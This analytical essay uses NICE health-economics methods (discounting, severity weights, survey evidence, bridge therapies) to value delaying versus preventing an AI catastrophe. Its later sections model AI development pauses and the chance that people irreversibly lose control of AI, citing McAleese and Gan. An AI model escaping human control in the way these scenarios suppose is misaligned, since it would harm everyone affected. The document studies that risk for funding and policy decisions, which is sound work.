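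Even 1.5% may be too high here, because it includes the Treasury's one-percentage-point allowance for disasters, and the example already includes the disaster in question. Some of the allowance covers other risks, but removing all of it would leave a rate of 0.5% and reduce the delay's credit to 2.8%.

Freeman and Groom would also use a rate of 1.5% instead of 3% for projects that protect society from disasters such as pandemics. If the value of health rose by 2% a year, later years would then count for slightly more than earlier ones, and the delay's credit would be a little below 2.6%. But they advise the Treasury not to rely too heavily on standard rates for the largest and most complex projects, and preventing the death of everyone alive would surely be one.

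The choice of rate also affects how a delay compares with other ways of helping people. Suppose a malaria net saves a child who goes on to live 60 healthy years. Without discounting, that is worth as much as giving 60 people the extra year from the delay. The equivalent is 27 people at NICE's usual rate of 3.5%, and 41 at 1.5%. A funder who uses the usual rate will find a delay more attractive relative to programmes that save children than at 1.5%, but not relative to a painkiller that works immediately.

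### Evidence that a cure lasts

These prevention figures all assume that the catastrophe never happens. NICE does not easily accept a similar claim about a cure. Before using the 1.5% rate, a committee must be confident that there is a "highly plausible case" that the benefits will last. When a model extends beyond a trial, NICE also expects analysts to test different assumptions, such as a benefit that fades or lasts only while patients take the drug.

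Measures against an AI catastrophe could fail in the same ways. A ban on building more powerful systems protects people only while governments enforce it. A safety technique might work on one generation of AI and fail on a more capable one. Either measure might delay the catastrophe without preventing it.

The risk of such a relapse can be included in the example. Suppose that, after prevention has apparently succeeded, there is still a constant yearly risk h of the catastrophe, starting in month 18. The expected gain per person is:

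years gained = (1 − e^(−h × 38.5)) ÷ h

| Yearly risk after "prevention" | Expected years gained | Credit for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 32.0 | 3.1% |
| 5% | 17.1 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9.8 | 10.2% |

A continuing risk reduces the value of later years much as a discount rate does. If that risk is 10% a year, most apparent prevention is a delay of uncertain length.

The neuroblastoma committee had far better evidence than anyone is likely to have about AI. It had data on hundreds of patients, including some on the older drug whom researchers had followed for 12 years, showing that relapses became rarer with time. The danger from AI might instead grow as the systems become more capable. Ten years without a catastrophe after the predicted date would therefore be weaker evidence of lasting safety than ten years without a relapse are of a cure. A claim to have delayed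 the catastrophe by one year needs much less evidence, because the measure only has to work for that year.

Prevention should get some credit even before anyone proves that it will last. The committee approved dinutuximab beta although it saw no practical way to establish the long-term benefit, and it considered several possible cure points instead of insisting on one. A funder could likewise consider several outcomes for an AI project. If the project is equally likely to prevent the catastrophe for good or to delay it by ten years, the expected gain is 24.25 years per person, and the one-year delay is worth 4.1% of that.

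However, a funder should not copy how NICE's exception handles doubt about whether a benefit will last. If a cure may not last, analysts already count fewer expected QALYs for it. The committee may then also refuse the 1.5% rate, which penalises the treatment twice for the same uncertainty. If prevention may not last, a funder should count fewer expected years from it, without raising the discount rate.

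## What the public says about short extensions, severe illness and cures

NICE defended giving extra weight to dying patients, and later to severely ill ones, partly by saying that the public wanted it. Some economists suspect that the public also values a cure more than the same amount of health gained in small steps. Researchers have tested these claims in surveys, most of them since NICE introduced its end-of-life rule in 2009. Respondents care a great deal about how much a treatment achieves but disagree about who should get priority.

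### Two ways of asking

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between two patients, or two groups of patients, who differ in several ways at once. *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2015) varied how long each patient would live without treatment, how much time the treatment would add, and the patient's quality of life. A question using its options might read as follows. Two adults are in full health but will die soon, and the health service can afford to treat only one. Patient A will live for 3 months without treatment, or 9 months with it. Patient B will live for 36 months without treatment, or 48 months with it. Which one should the health service treat?

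From thousands of such answers, researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a patient's score, V. The chance that somebody chooses A is then:

chance of choosing A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

In Shah and colleagues' results, each added year in full health raises a patient's score by 2.39, and each year the patient would have lived without treatment lowers it by 0.07. Meeting NICE's end-of-life conditions raises it by 0.37. Patient A scores 1.55 and patient B scores 2.19, so about 65% of people would choose to treat B, who is further from death but gains twice as much.

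In a person trade-off, respondents judge how many patients of one kind matter as much as 100 patients of another. For example, they might choose whether a health service should extend the lives of 100 terminally ill patients by three months or improve the quality of life of 100 people with a non-fatal illness. If a respondent chooses the second group, the researcher shrinks that group until the respondent finds the two options equally good. Someone who reaches that point at 50 patients values treating each of them twice as much as treating a terminally ill patient.

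In *Eliciting societal preferences for burden of illness, therapeutic improvement*, Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2013) tried both methods in a pilot survey of 3,000 people. In their person trade-off, they cut the preferred group by ten patients at a time until the respondent switched to the other group or could not decide, then added five back and asked once more. The answers were hard to analyse, so they used a discrete choice experiment for their main survey.

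### Extra months for dying patients

In 2012, Shah and colleagues surveyed 3,969 adults in England and Wales in a study partly funded by NICE. Each person answered ten questions. The researchers told respondents that this was the only opportunity for treatment, to stop them choosing a patient in the hope of a later cure.

The results give some support to the end-of-life rule, but not much. If both patients in the example gained 12 months, about 64% of people would choose the one with 3 months to live. But a gain of about nine months for that patient scores the same as 12 months for the other, so each of the dying patient's months counts only about 1.3 times as much, compared with about 1.7 times under NICE's rule.

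Even the 1.3 may be too high. Most of it comes from the 0.37 for meeting NICE's conditions, which include a gain of at least three months. When Shah and colleagues defined end of life only by closeness to death, the effect was small and not statistically significant. In three of the questions, the two patients gained equally from treatment, but one had less time to live and worse health ahead. On average, 66% of respondents chose the patient who was better off.

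The experiment has an important limit when applied to a one-year delay. Even the best-off patient would die within five years without treatment, so people were choosing between patients who were all fairly close to death. The results can't show how people would compare somebody with 18 months left to somebody with 40 years left.

Other researchers have found more support for dying patients. Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2014) compared life extensions of six or 18 months at the end of life with temporary improvements in quality of life for other patients. People valued the life extensions more, although both gave the same number of QALYs. This held whether people said what they would pay themselves or made person trade-offs.

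Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2018) reviewed 23 studies in a second paper, *Valuing health at the end of life*. Eight supported giving extra weight to dying patients, 11 did not, and four had mixed or unclear results. The British studies mostly found no support, which counts against NICE's rule. Morrell, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, also found no support for extra weight among 905 people in the UK, and cite three newer studies with the same result.

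The public also seems to want something different for dying patients from what the rule offered. In *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?*, 1,496 people in the UK chose between three treatments. Only 6% chose three extra months of life for terminally ill patients, while 43% chose to relieve symptoms in the last year of life and 51% chose to help people with a non-terminal illness. Respondents weren't told the size of each benefit, and the third treatment helped people for the rest of their lives, so some of that 51% may have chosen it because they thought it offered the largest gain. That explanation works less well for why far more people chose symptom relief than life extension.

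### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that some surveys ask people about their own health and others ask them to decide for society. In Shah and colleagues' review, three of the four studies that asked what people would pay found support for extra weight at the end of life. These studies mostly asked people to imagine that they were the patient. Among the studies in which people decided for society, the count was five in favour and eight against.

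People facing death may offer large sums because money will soon be useless to them, except as a legacy. Economists call this the "dead-anyway" effect. It makes such offers a poor guide to public spending, because a health service could spend the same money on other patients.

Survey results also depend on which answers people can give. In two studies, people divided a budget between patients with 18 months to live and patients with 60 months. The most popular choice was an even split, and between two thirds and three quarters of people did not give more to those with 18 months. Discrete choice experiments usually make people choose one patient over the other. Shah and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks both patients equally deserving might then choose the healthier one, to offset the people they expect to choose the dying one.

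Small details of a survey also affect people's answers. In Shah and colleagues' own experiment, people tended to pick whichever patient was at the bottom of the screen. Studies that used diagrams to show the choices more often found support for dying patients, perhaps because a very short life looks starker in a picture. But the one study that tested diagrams directly found that they made no difference.

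People can also contradict themselves within a single survey. *Eliciting societal preferences for weighting QALYs according to burden of illness* (Rowen, Brazier and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 3,669 people using a design very like that of Shah and colleagues, and got the opposite result. Respondents strongly favoured dying patients, treating closeness to death as worth 3.3 QALYs. Yet when the same people chose between two general principles, only 12% said the health service should give priority to extending the lives of patients expected to die soon, while 88% preferred priority for patients who would benefit most.

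Some respondents had probably misunderstood the task. About 39% at some point chose a group that had lost less health and would gain less from treatment, but would end up with more QALYs in total. Rowen and colleagues suspect that these people were picking the life they would rather live instead of the patients they would rather treat. Leaving them out hardly changed the result for dying patients, but it strengthened support for the severely ill.

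When people say one thing in principle and another in a particular case, it is hard to know which answer to believe. Questions about particular cases have the advantage of requiring a trade-off. But few people hold a considered view on whether six months for one stranger is worth more than a year for another, and they may be making one up on the spot. Half of Morrell and colleagues' respondents answered all 15 questions within four minutes, or about 16 seconds each.

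### Does a cure deserve extra weight?

Hampson, Mott and colleagues (2019), in *Public Preferences for Health Gains and Cures*, tested whether people value a cure for more than the health it brings. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug industry's trade body, commissioned and paid for the work. Its members sell cures, so they would have benefited if the study had found that people value cures this way.

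The 1,000 respondents, broadly representative of the UK population, chose between groups of 35-year-old patients. The groups differed in five ways:

- how early the patients would die with their current care
- their quality of life with that care
- how many years the new treatment would add
- how much it would improve their quality of life
- how many patients it would treat, from 100 to 800

Hampson and colleagues' survey labelled a treatment a cure if it restored patients to a normal lifespan in full health. People chose these treatments no more often than the size of the gain would predict. The label changed the average score by −0.008, which is practically zero, while a gain of 40 years added 3.55.

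Reactions to the label varied widely around that average. The model allowed them to differ from person to person, and their estimated standard deviation was 2.2. If the model is right, many people favoured cures as such and about as many avoided them.

Hampson and colleagues advise caution because their definition of a cure was very strict. A gene therapy that gave a child 50 good years but left some disability would not have counted as a cure. The survey also did not mention that a cure might be a one-off treatment or save the health service money later, so people may have overlooked these advantages.

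In one extra question, 74% of people chose a cure over a non-curative treatment that gave the same total number of QALYs. The cure treated fewer patients and gave each of them more QALYs, so people may have preferred the larger gain per patient rather than the cure itself.

Respondents in Morrell and colleagues' study would fund a new treatment for people expected to die within two years over one for people with an already curable condition only if the first gave almost 16 more QALYs. It seems odd to value another treatment for a curable condition so highly. Some respondents may have thought that the new treatment was the cure, although the wording of each question contradicted this. Morrell and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a strong preference for cures, but Hampson and colleagues' experiment tested that idea more directly.

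For the AI example, Hampson and colleagues' result suggests crediting prevention with the 38.5 years it gives each person and adding no bonus for ending the danger.

### How much more is a larger gain worth?

Rowen and colleagues tested for the Department of Health whether people value health gains in proportion to their size. The department was then considering higher prices for drugs that brought a big improvement. Respondents preferred larger gains, but each further QALY added less to a treatment's score than the one before. To support the higher prices, each further QALY would have had to add more.

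The experiment combined the answers of people who saw normal lifespans of 5, 20, 40 and 80 years. Leaving out the effect of being close to death, the score for a gain of Q QALYs was:

score = 0.281 × Q − 0.004 × Q²

With these figures, the delay in the example scores 0.277 and prevention scores 4.89, so the delay's credit rises from 2.6% to 5.7%. But the formula should not be applied to a gain as large as prevention's 38.5 QALYs. Above about 35 QALYs, it implies that a longer life is worth less. For respondents who were shown a normal lifespan of 40 years, as in the example, that decline starts at only 14 QALYs, and the largest gain possible was 21.

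Hampson and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a separate score for each length of life gained. The table compares those scores with a simple count of years.

| Years gained | Score | Share of the score for 40 years | Share of 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 14% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1.41 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 2.35 | 66% | 50% |
| 40 | 3.55 | 100% | 100% |

If these scores applied to a delay of catastrophe, a ten-year delay would deserve considerably more credit than it would get from simply counting years, and a five-year delay only slightly more. The experiment did not include gains as short as one year, but there is no sign in the figures that very short gains earn a large bonus.

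The preference for dying patients that Rowen and colleagues found could raise the delay's credit further. NICE's rule multiplied the gain, but their results add a fixed bonus of 3.3 QALYs to any treatment that extends life by at least three months. If both options get the bonus, the delay is worth 4.3 QALYs and prevention 41.8, so the delay is worth about 10% as much as prevention. But the same bonus would make three extra months in full health, or 0.25 QALYs, count for almost 3.6. The experiment's design allowed only for adding a bonus, not for multiplying the gain, so the fixed amount is probably a poor description of what people want.

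### Many small gains or a few large ones

A donor choosing between delaying AI catastrophe and buying malaria nets has to compare a small gain for many people with a large gain for a few. Adding up QALYs makes the two equal if the totals match, but survey respondents do not always value them equally.

Hampson and colleagues' figures favour the child. Giving 40 years to each of 100 patients scores 3.55, while giving five years to each of 800 scores 1.91, though both add 4,000 years. People valued each additional year less as the gain per patient grew, but the value they placed on each additional patient fell even faster as the number of patients grew. Because the model estimated the two effects separately, it could not show whether people care more about the number of patients when each has more to gain.

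According to a review that Hampson and colleagues cite, most earlier studies found instead that people would rather give small gains to many patients than large gains to a few. In some studies, this held only when the gains were above a certain size. Rowen and colleagues mention two such studies, with cut-offs of 2.6 and nine years, both longer than the one-year delay. Below the cut-off, people preferred to concentrate the benefit on fewer patients, perhaps because very small gains seemed hardly worth having.

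When Rowen and colleagues asked people about the principle, 82% said the health service should consider the total benefit, regardless of how many patients share it. About 8% wanted priority for large gains to a few patients, and about 10% for small gains to many. A donor who adds up the years would be following the majority view in that survey, although people's choices in some experiments differ from it.

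### Severe illness

There is better support for helping severely ill patients, though people disagree about what makes an illness severe. In *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (*Value in Health*, 2026), Hayes, Radu and colleagues used person trade-offs to test NICE's severity modifier, with 990 complete responses. The ABPI commissioned and funded the work, according to an earlier report on it by Hayes and colleagues.

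Respondents compared patients who had lost various shares of their future health with patients who had lost 20% of it. The value they placed on helping the sicker group rose with severity until that group had lost about 65%, then levelled off. On the same measure, NICE gives extra weight only from 85%. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the public's concern starts at a much lower severity than NICE's rule does, and that people would give severely ill patients more extra weight than NICE does at almost every level.

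The companies that paid for the research would benefit from that conclusion, since a more generous modifier would let them charge more. That is not a reason to dismiss it, but it would be good to see it repeated with other funding. NICE's cut-offs for absolute losses are also hard to compare with the survey's, because NICE's use discounted QALYs.

In the example, an AI catastrophe that was certain to happen in 18 months would take away 96% of people's remaining years, well past the point where the extra weight the public gives to severity levels off. If a funder judged severity by people's average prospects, a probability of about 68% would be enough to reach that point. At 10%, people would lose less on average than the mildly ill comparison group, so the survey would give no reason for extra weight.

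In December 2025, NICE published the results of a public dialogue. Thirty people, chosen for their varied backgrounds, were invited to four workshops totalling ten hours, where they heard from experts and debated the severity modifier. Twenty-three attended all four. The group was too small to estimate what share of the public holds a view, but the dialogue can show how people's views change when they have time to think.

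Many participants accepted extra weight for severe illness from the start. They were much less sure about extending life near its end, and many thought palliative care, which relieves pain and distress, mattered more. They preferred the severity modifier to the old end-of-life rule, but were unhappy that so many of the treatments benefiting from it were for incurable cancers. They also thought its cut-offs were arbitrary, and some asked why the weight did not rise gradually with severity.

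Their views changed most when they learned that other patients lose care to pay for new treatments, which few had realised. Many then wanted NICE to use the modifier rarely, for treatments that work very well. Some still wanted a higher threshold for all treatments, which would take even more care from other patients.

Participants strongly supported giving extra weight to treatments that stop an illness becoming severe. They would presumably disagree with NICE's rule favouring the cure in the vaccination example. A funder who shared their view would have another reason to reward measures taken before a catastrophe, but that reason applies to both delay and prevention.

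NICE expects the study of severity weights by the end of 2027. It will combine a larger survey with interviews or similar research to help explain people's answers.

### From different patients to the same people

In almost all these surveys, people chose which patients to help and which to leave untreated. Delaying an AI catastrophe and preventing one both help everyone alive, so most of the disagreement described above doesn't affect how much credit a delay should get relative to prevention.

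The evidence on larger gains is more relevant, but how it applies to a delay of AI catastrophe depends on people's reasons for their answers. When people give less than twice the score to a gain twice as large, they may think that later years add less to a person's life, or they may feel sorry for the patients who would otherwise get nothing. Only the first reason would raise the credit for a delay, because a delay does not leave anyone without treatment so that somebody else can have forty years.

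Comparing a delay with other spending does involve different people, at least if the catastrophe is uncertain. In that case, the surveys give a donor little reason to pay more for a delay merely because it comes shortly before people would die. If the catastrophe is certain, a child saved by a malaria net has the same 18 months left as everyone else, so there is no healthier group over which the dying could have priority.

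The objection to asking people what they would pay for their own survival is also weaker if catastrophe is certain. That objection assumes that other patients could have used the money. If everyone is about to die, nobody can use money saved for later or leave it to heirs. It would then be sensible to offer large sums for a delay as well as for prevention, but such offers would not show that the two were equally valuable.

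### Should public preferences set the credit?

There is a good case for asking the public how to spend a health budget, since they pay for it and may one day need it. But Rowen and colleagues say that a reason for giving some health gains extra weight needs a moral justification as well as support in surveys. For example, people often favour younger patients, but that doesn't make a rule based on age fair, and such a rule might be unlawful discrimination in the UK.

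It is also unclear whose preferences to follow when people disagree. In the survey of 1,496 people, about 37% agreed most with maximising health for the money spent, while 49% leaned towards the view that life is precious and patients should get treatment if they want it, whatever the cost. Averaging the two views might satisfy neither group. These broad views also don't reliably predict what people choose. Only 9% of those who leaned towards the second view put extending the lives of terminally ill patients first.

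Some of these difficulties are smaller for a delay of AI catastrophe. Participants in NICE's dialogue objected that healthy members of the public set the quality weights for illnesses they have never had. In the example, everyone answering the survey would have their own life at stake.

People's preferences could help test the assumption that the first extra year is worth the same as each later one, but they cannot establish how long a measure would delay the catastrophe or how likely it is to work. The surveys above did not test the assumption directly, but researchers could do so with a version of the gamble that Zeckhauser and Shepard proposed for quality weights. They would ask people to imagine having 18 months to live and choosing between one more year for certain and some chance of another 38.5 years. Someone who found the two options equally good when that chance was 10% would be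 giving the delay a credit of 10%.

The answers would depend on the wording and on how people feel about risk, as well as on how they value time. The Norwegians who preferred a chance of delaying a heart attack for a long time to the certainty of a short delay might accept quite a low chance of prevention, which would mean a low credit for the delay. A parent who badly wanted one more year with a child might demand a much higher chance. Either answer would be a better reason to move away from 2.6% than a stranger's view about which of two cancer patients to treat.

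## Treatments that keep a patient alive until a cure arrives

In the example so far, nobody uses the extra twelve months to avert the catastrophe. But people who want to slow AI development usually hope researchers will use the time to make AI safe. Some medical treatments, called bridge treatments, similarly keep a patient alive until a cure can be given, and most of their value comes from the cure.

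### One therapy as a bridge and as a cure

NICE commissioned a mock appraisal to test whether its methods would work for treatments made from living cells. Hettle, Corbett and colleagues did the analysis at the University of York and published it in *The assessment and appraisal of regenerative medicines and cell therapy products* (2017). They chose CAR-T cell therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, engineer them to attack the cancer and put them back. The patients were children and young adults, aged 14 on average, with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia that had resisted treatment or relapsed at least twice.

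The therapy could be used as a bridge, clearing the leukaemia for long enough to allow a stem cell transplant, which may cure the patient. It could also be used as an intended cure, making the transplant unnecessary for most patients. No CAR-T therapy was licensed yet, so Hettle and colleagues created a hypothetical product for each use, based on results from small early trials.

For the bridge, they relied on a trial in which 14 of 21 patients went into remission and ten had transplants. They compared it with a trial of clofarabine, a chemotherapy drug, in which nine of 61 patients had transplants, seven of them without having reached remission. The model sorts patients by their condition two months after treatment starts:

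| Condition after two months | CAR-T | Clofarabine | Average survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, no detectable leukaemia | 47.6% | 1.6% | 43.7 years |
| Transplant, traces of leukaemia | 0% | 1.6% | 22.4 years |
| Transplant without remission | 0% | 11.5% | 16.7 years |
| No transplant | 47.3% | 52.5% | 0.35 years |
| Dead | 5.0% | 32.7% | none |

In both roles, Hettle and colleagues treated anyone still alive after five years as cured, although they assumed survivors would die at about nine times the normal rate for their age. They discounted costs and health at 3.5% a year.

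| | Bridge | Intended cure |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs with CAR-T | 8.82 | 11.18 |
| QALYs with clofarabine | 1.36 | 1.11 |
| QALYs gained | 7.46 | 10.07 |
| Assumed price of CAR-T | £356,100 | £528,600 |
| Extra cost, including other care | £373,166 | £503,256 |
| Cost per QALY | £49,995 | £49,994 |

The two costs per QALY match because Hettle and colleagues chose prices that put both near £50,000, the most NICE would pay per QALY under its end-of-life rule. The QALY gains are more informative. The bridge adds about three quarters as many QALYs as the intended cure, but the figures come from different trials and do not show which role is better for a given patient.

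### What makes the bridge valuable

Almost all of the bridge's value comes from the transplant. Patients who don't get one survive about four more months on average, whichever treatment they had. If transplants did not exist, CAR-T would give each patient only about 0.1 extra QALYs in this model, mainly by preventing some early deaths. At the assumed price, that would cost around £3 million per QALY.

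The appraisal body for Wales had already seen this pattern with two chemotherapy drugs for leukaemia, clofarabine and nelarabine. Hettle and colleagues report that it approved them only for patients whose doctors planned to follow the drug with a transplant. Nelarabine cost £102,281 per QALY if the analysis counted only survival during the trial. The figure fell to £51,169 if the analysis assumed that patients lived for two years after a transplant, and to £25,523 if it assumed that those who survived the first year then had a normal lifespan.

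A funder could apply a similar condition to a pause in AI development and pay a high price for it only if somebody has a credible plan for using the time.

### How the appraisal handled uncertainty

Hettle and colleagues ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. On average, CAR-T cost £55,090 per QALY as a bridge and £50,906 as an intended cure, both over the limit. It had a 26% chance of being worth its price as a bridge and a 51% chance as an intended cure.

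They also estimated how much health the NHS could expect to lose by making the wrong decision. With about 38 patients a year for ten years, the expected loss was 56 QALYs for the bridge and 305 for the cure. Part of the difference arises because the bridge was further over the limit, so rejecting it was safer. A 10% price cut brought the bridge almost exactly to the limit and raised its expected loss to 131 QALYs, still below the cure's 209 after the same cut.

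Another advantage of the bridge is that doctors already know a good deal about transplants. Its long-term survival figures came largely from other studies, while the cure's had to come from the CAR-T trial itself. When Hettle and colleagues imagined up to five years of follow-up instead of about ten months, the cure's expected loss fell from 305 QALYs to 41. The bridge's expected loss did not change, because the model still took survival after a transplant from other studies. Hettle and colleagues call this a limitation, since in reality longer follow-up would also test whether transplants work as well after CAR-T.

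NICE's panel thought neither version was likely to be good value at the assumed price. It was more interested in a leasing scheme under which the NHS would pay £2,756 a month for the bridge for as long as the patient lived. Leasing reduced the expected loss from 56 QALYs to 22 for the bridge, and from 305 to 66 for the cure.

*Exploring the Assessment and Appraisal of Regenerative Medicines and Cell Therapy Products* (2017), a critique from OHE, called the presentation of uncertainty potentially misleading. It also recommended changing the end-of-life rule and the conditions for the 1.5% discount rate for such therapies. One panel member also questioned the end-of-life rule, because a cure can add decades of life rather than months.

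### Cures that do not exist yet

The leukaemia patients were waiting for an operation that surgeons already knew how to do, but sometimes the cure has yet to be invented. People with chronic myeloid leukaemia who were still alive in 2001 could take imatinib, a new drug that let many of them live for years. Any earlier treatment that had kept them alive until then turned out to be worth more than the months it added by itself. Health economists call this extra benefit the option value of survival.

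Suppose a drug gives a patient one more year at a quality weight of 0.7, and there is a 5% chance that a cure worth 20 QALYs becomes available during that year. The drug's own benefit is 0.7 QALYs and its option value is 1 QALY (0.05 × 20), so an appraisal that excluded future cures would leave out more than half of the total 1.7 QALYs.

There are good reasons to be wary of adding option value to every appraisal. The 5% is a forecast of an invention, and people can easily be too optimistic if they think of diseases like chronic myeloid leukaemia, where a breakthrough came. Many patients with other cancers have lived an extra year without a new treatment arriving. The company selling the first drug would also have a strong incentive to predict a cure.

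The health service will also have to pay for the cure. At £25,000 per QALY, a cure that gives a patient 20 QALYs could sell for £500,000. If the manufacturer charges that much, other patients lose as many QALYs as the cured patient gains, and the option is worth nothing to the health service as a whole. The CAR-T appraisal gave almost exactly this result at the assumed prices, with a net gain of 0.001 QALYs per patient, assuming that £50,000 spent elsewhere buys one QALY.

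This second objection is weaker for an AI catastrophe. Safety research and a pause both cost money, but no seller could charge the world the full value of everyone's remaining life. Forecasting the cure is at least as hard as it is in medicine.

### The example with a chance of prevention

Suppose the one-year delay creates a chance q that somebody then prevents the catastrophe for good. Everyone gains the extra year. If prevention succeeds, they also gain the 37.5 years between month 30 and the end of their normal lives. The expected gain per person is:

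value of the delay = 1 + 37.5 × q

| Chance of prevention, q | QALYs per person | Share of the benefit of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.6% |
| 2.7% | 2 | 5.2% |
| 10% | 4.75 | 12% |
| 20% | 8.5 | 22% |
| 50% | 19.75 | 51% |

A chance q of only 2.7% doubles the delay's value. NICE's highest severity weight, 1.7, adds 0.7 QALYs to the extra year, as does a q of 1.9%. Whether q is 1% or 20% therefore matters much more than disputes about discounting or severity, so someone who wants a large credit for a delay has to argue for a value of q. Saying that more time must help somehow is not enough, because that would be true even if q were 0.1%, which would add less than 0.04 QALYs.

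The comparison with other spending changes just as much. At £25,000 per QALY, the project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the delay was worth £200 million, but it is worth £1.7 billion if q is 20%.

Only prevention that would not have happened without the delay counts towards q. If the catastrophe is uncertain, q is the share of the risk that the delay removes. For instance, a delay that lowers the risk from 50% to 40% has a q of 20%, because it averts one in five of the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened. Its credit is again 22% of the benefit of removing the risk entirely.

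The formula also assumes that prevention is permanent, which is hard to establish even for a cancer cure. It leaves out any benefits of advanced AI that people lose by waiting.

### Estimates of how much safety a pause buys

An early estimate of q is very low. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take around 50 years to solve. McAleese guessed that progress would be roughly steady overall, with some factors, such as a growing number of researchers, speeding it up and others, such as running out of easy problems, slowing it down.

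One point out of 50 is a q of 2%, so the delay is worth 1.75 QALYs, or 4.5% of the benefit of prevention. McAleese also warned that a delay leaves more time for other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might have prevented. If those risks grew by more than about one point a year, delaying would do more harm than good.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a much more detailed model of the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Safety research in the model builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

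Gan set the strength of that effect using a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that strict regulation could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan modelled this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, and calculated that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to achieve that reduction.

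The 40% is therefore an assumption of the model and not evidence that a pause works that well. Gan says nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. The model is more useful for seeing what follows if the research is less productive or the lab does more of it.

The table's rows for less productive research use Gan's formula with the full-speed risk held at 75%. The last column applies the resulting q to the example. Its values are approximate because in Gan's model the catastrophe can happen at any point during the 18 months.

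| One-year delay | Risk before and after | q | Share of the benefit of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's guess | 50% to 49% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Gan, research a tenth as productive | 75% to 72% | 4% | 6% |
| Gan, research half as productive | 75% to 57% | 24% | 26% |
| Gan, main assumptions | 75% to 40% | 47% | 48% |
| Gan, research computing power moved to safety | 75% to 15% | 80% | 81% |

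The last row shows the effect of a lab using its pause for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a lab normally uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5% for safety. Moving the half used for capabilities to safety makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast. If the lab instead used all its computing power to serve customers, safety knowledge would grow at half the usual rate, and the risk would fall only to about 57%, as in the row for half-productive research.

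So q could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 80%, and choosing a value is a matter of judgement. McAleese was writing about a small field in 2022, while Gan's model describes a time when AI can do much of the work. That is a good reason to expect a month of safety research to achieve more than it did in 2022, but we can't tell from this how much more. Research on more capable systems might also be harder. If safety research achieved nothing, the same 12-month pause would slightly raise the risk in Gan's formula, because people would spend longer exposed to the existing systems.

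### Why a late pause can do harm

Gan distinguishes the danger from having an AI system of a given capability in use, which builds up every month, from the danger that comes with each step to a more capable system. A pause stops only the second. Gan measures both as a hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month. The monthly hazards over the 18 months add up to 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% risk (1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75).

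For a short pause, the total hazard saved per month is:

saving = m × A − w

In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard while pausing. At the start, a one-month pause reduces the total hazard by mA − w = 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%.

The saving shrinks as development goes on, because less danger lies ahead and the systems already in use are more dangerous. It turns negative at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if the lab moves its research computing power to safety during the pause, and month 14.8 if the lab serves only customers. By the end of month 18, the hazard during a pause is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause would carry a risk of more than 40% and protect almost nothing.

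Delay is a little like making a leukaemia patient wait for a transplant. Early on, waiting may allow a better remission, but a patient who is deteriorating quickly may die before the operation.

This result depends on several assumptions. Gan's main model counts no danger after month 18, because a top-level AI still under control might help make its successors safe. If danger continues after that, knowledge gained late is worth more. More capable AI may also make safety research more productive, and early discoveries may not apply to later systems. In a version where research productivity triples over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer helps by the end, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 from pausing immediately.

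Rivals could shorten the useful life of any pause. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a leading country with a rival six months behind. If the leader halts, the rival takes about a year to catch up, partly because it can no longer learn as much from the leader. A joint pause can last longer, but computing power keeps growing, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could reach the frontier. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9, or month 25.5 if they also do matching safety research that each can verify.

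An estimate of q should include the chance that the pause breaks down. If q would be 47% with everyone keeping to the pause, but the pause has a 50% chance of holding and achieves nothing otherwise, the overall q is about 23%.

### Crediting the same prevention twice

Analysts can credit the same years of life to both a bridge treatment and the cure it leads to. In the CAR-T appraisal, nearly all of the 8.82 QALYs came after a transplant, so an appraisal of the transplants could include most of them too. Hettle and colleagues avoided one common error by including the cost of the transplants and the care after them, which added about £50,000 per patient. The gain of 7.46 QALYs comes from the whole sequence, and a health service that also credited it to the transplant team would overestimate the QALYs gained by a factor of about two.

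The same thing can happen with a pause and the safety research done during it. Suppose the research in the example cannot succeed within 18 months, but has a 20% chance of preventing the catastrophe if it gets another year. The research alone gives 0 QALYs, the delay alone gives 1, and the two together give 8.5.

A funder can correctly value the delay at 8.5 QALYs per person if the research will happen anyway, and another can correctly value the research at 7.5 if the delay is already certain. But these values add up to 16, nearly twice the 8.5 QALYs each person gains. A funder paying for both should count the 8.5 once and compare it with the combined cost.

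People sometimes want to divide the credit, for example to compare the records of two charities. One method, the Shapley value, averages what each contributes when it comes first and when it comes second. The delay adds 1 QALY if it comes first and 8.5 if it comes second, so it gets 4.75. The research adds 0 if it comes first and 7.5 if it comes second, so it gets 3.75. The shares add up to the full 8.5 QALYs, but this split is a convention and should not replace calculating what happens if a funder pays for one more project.

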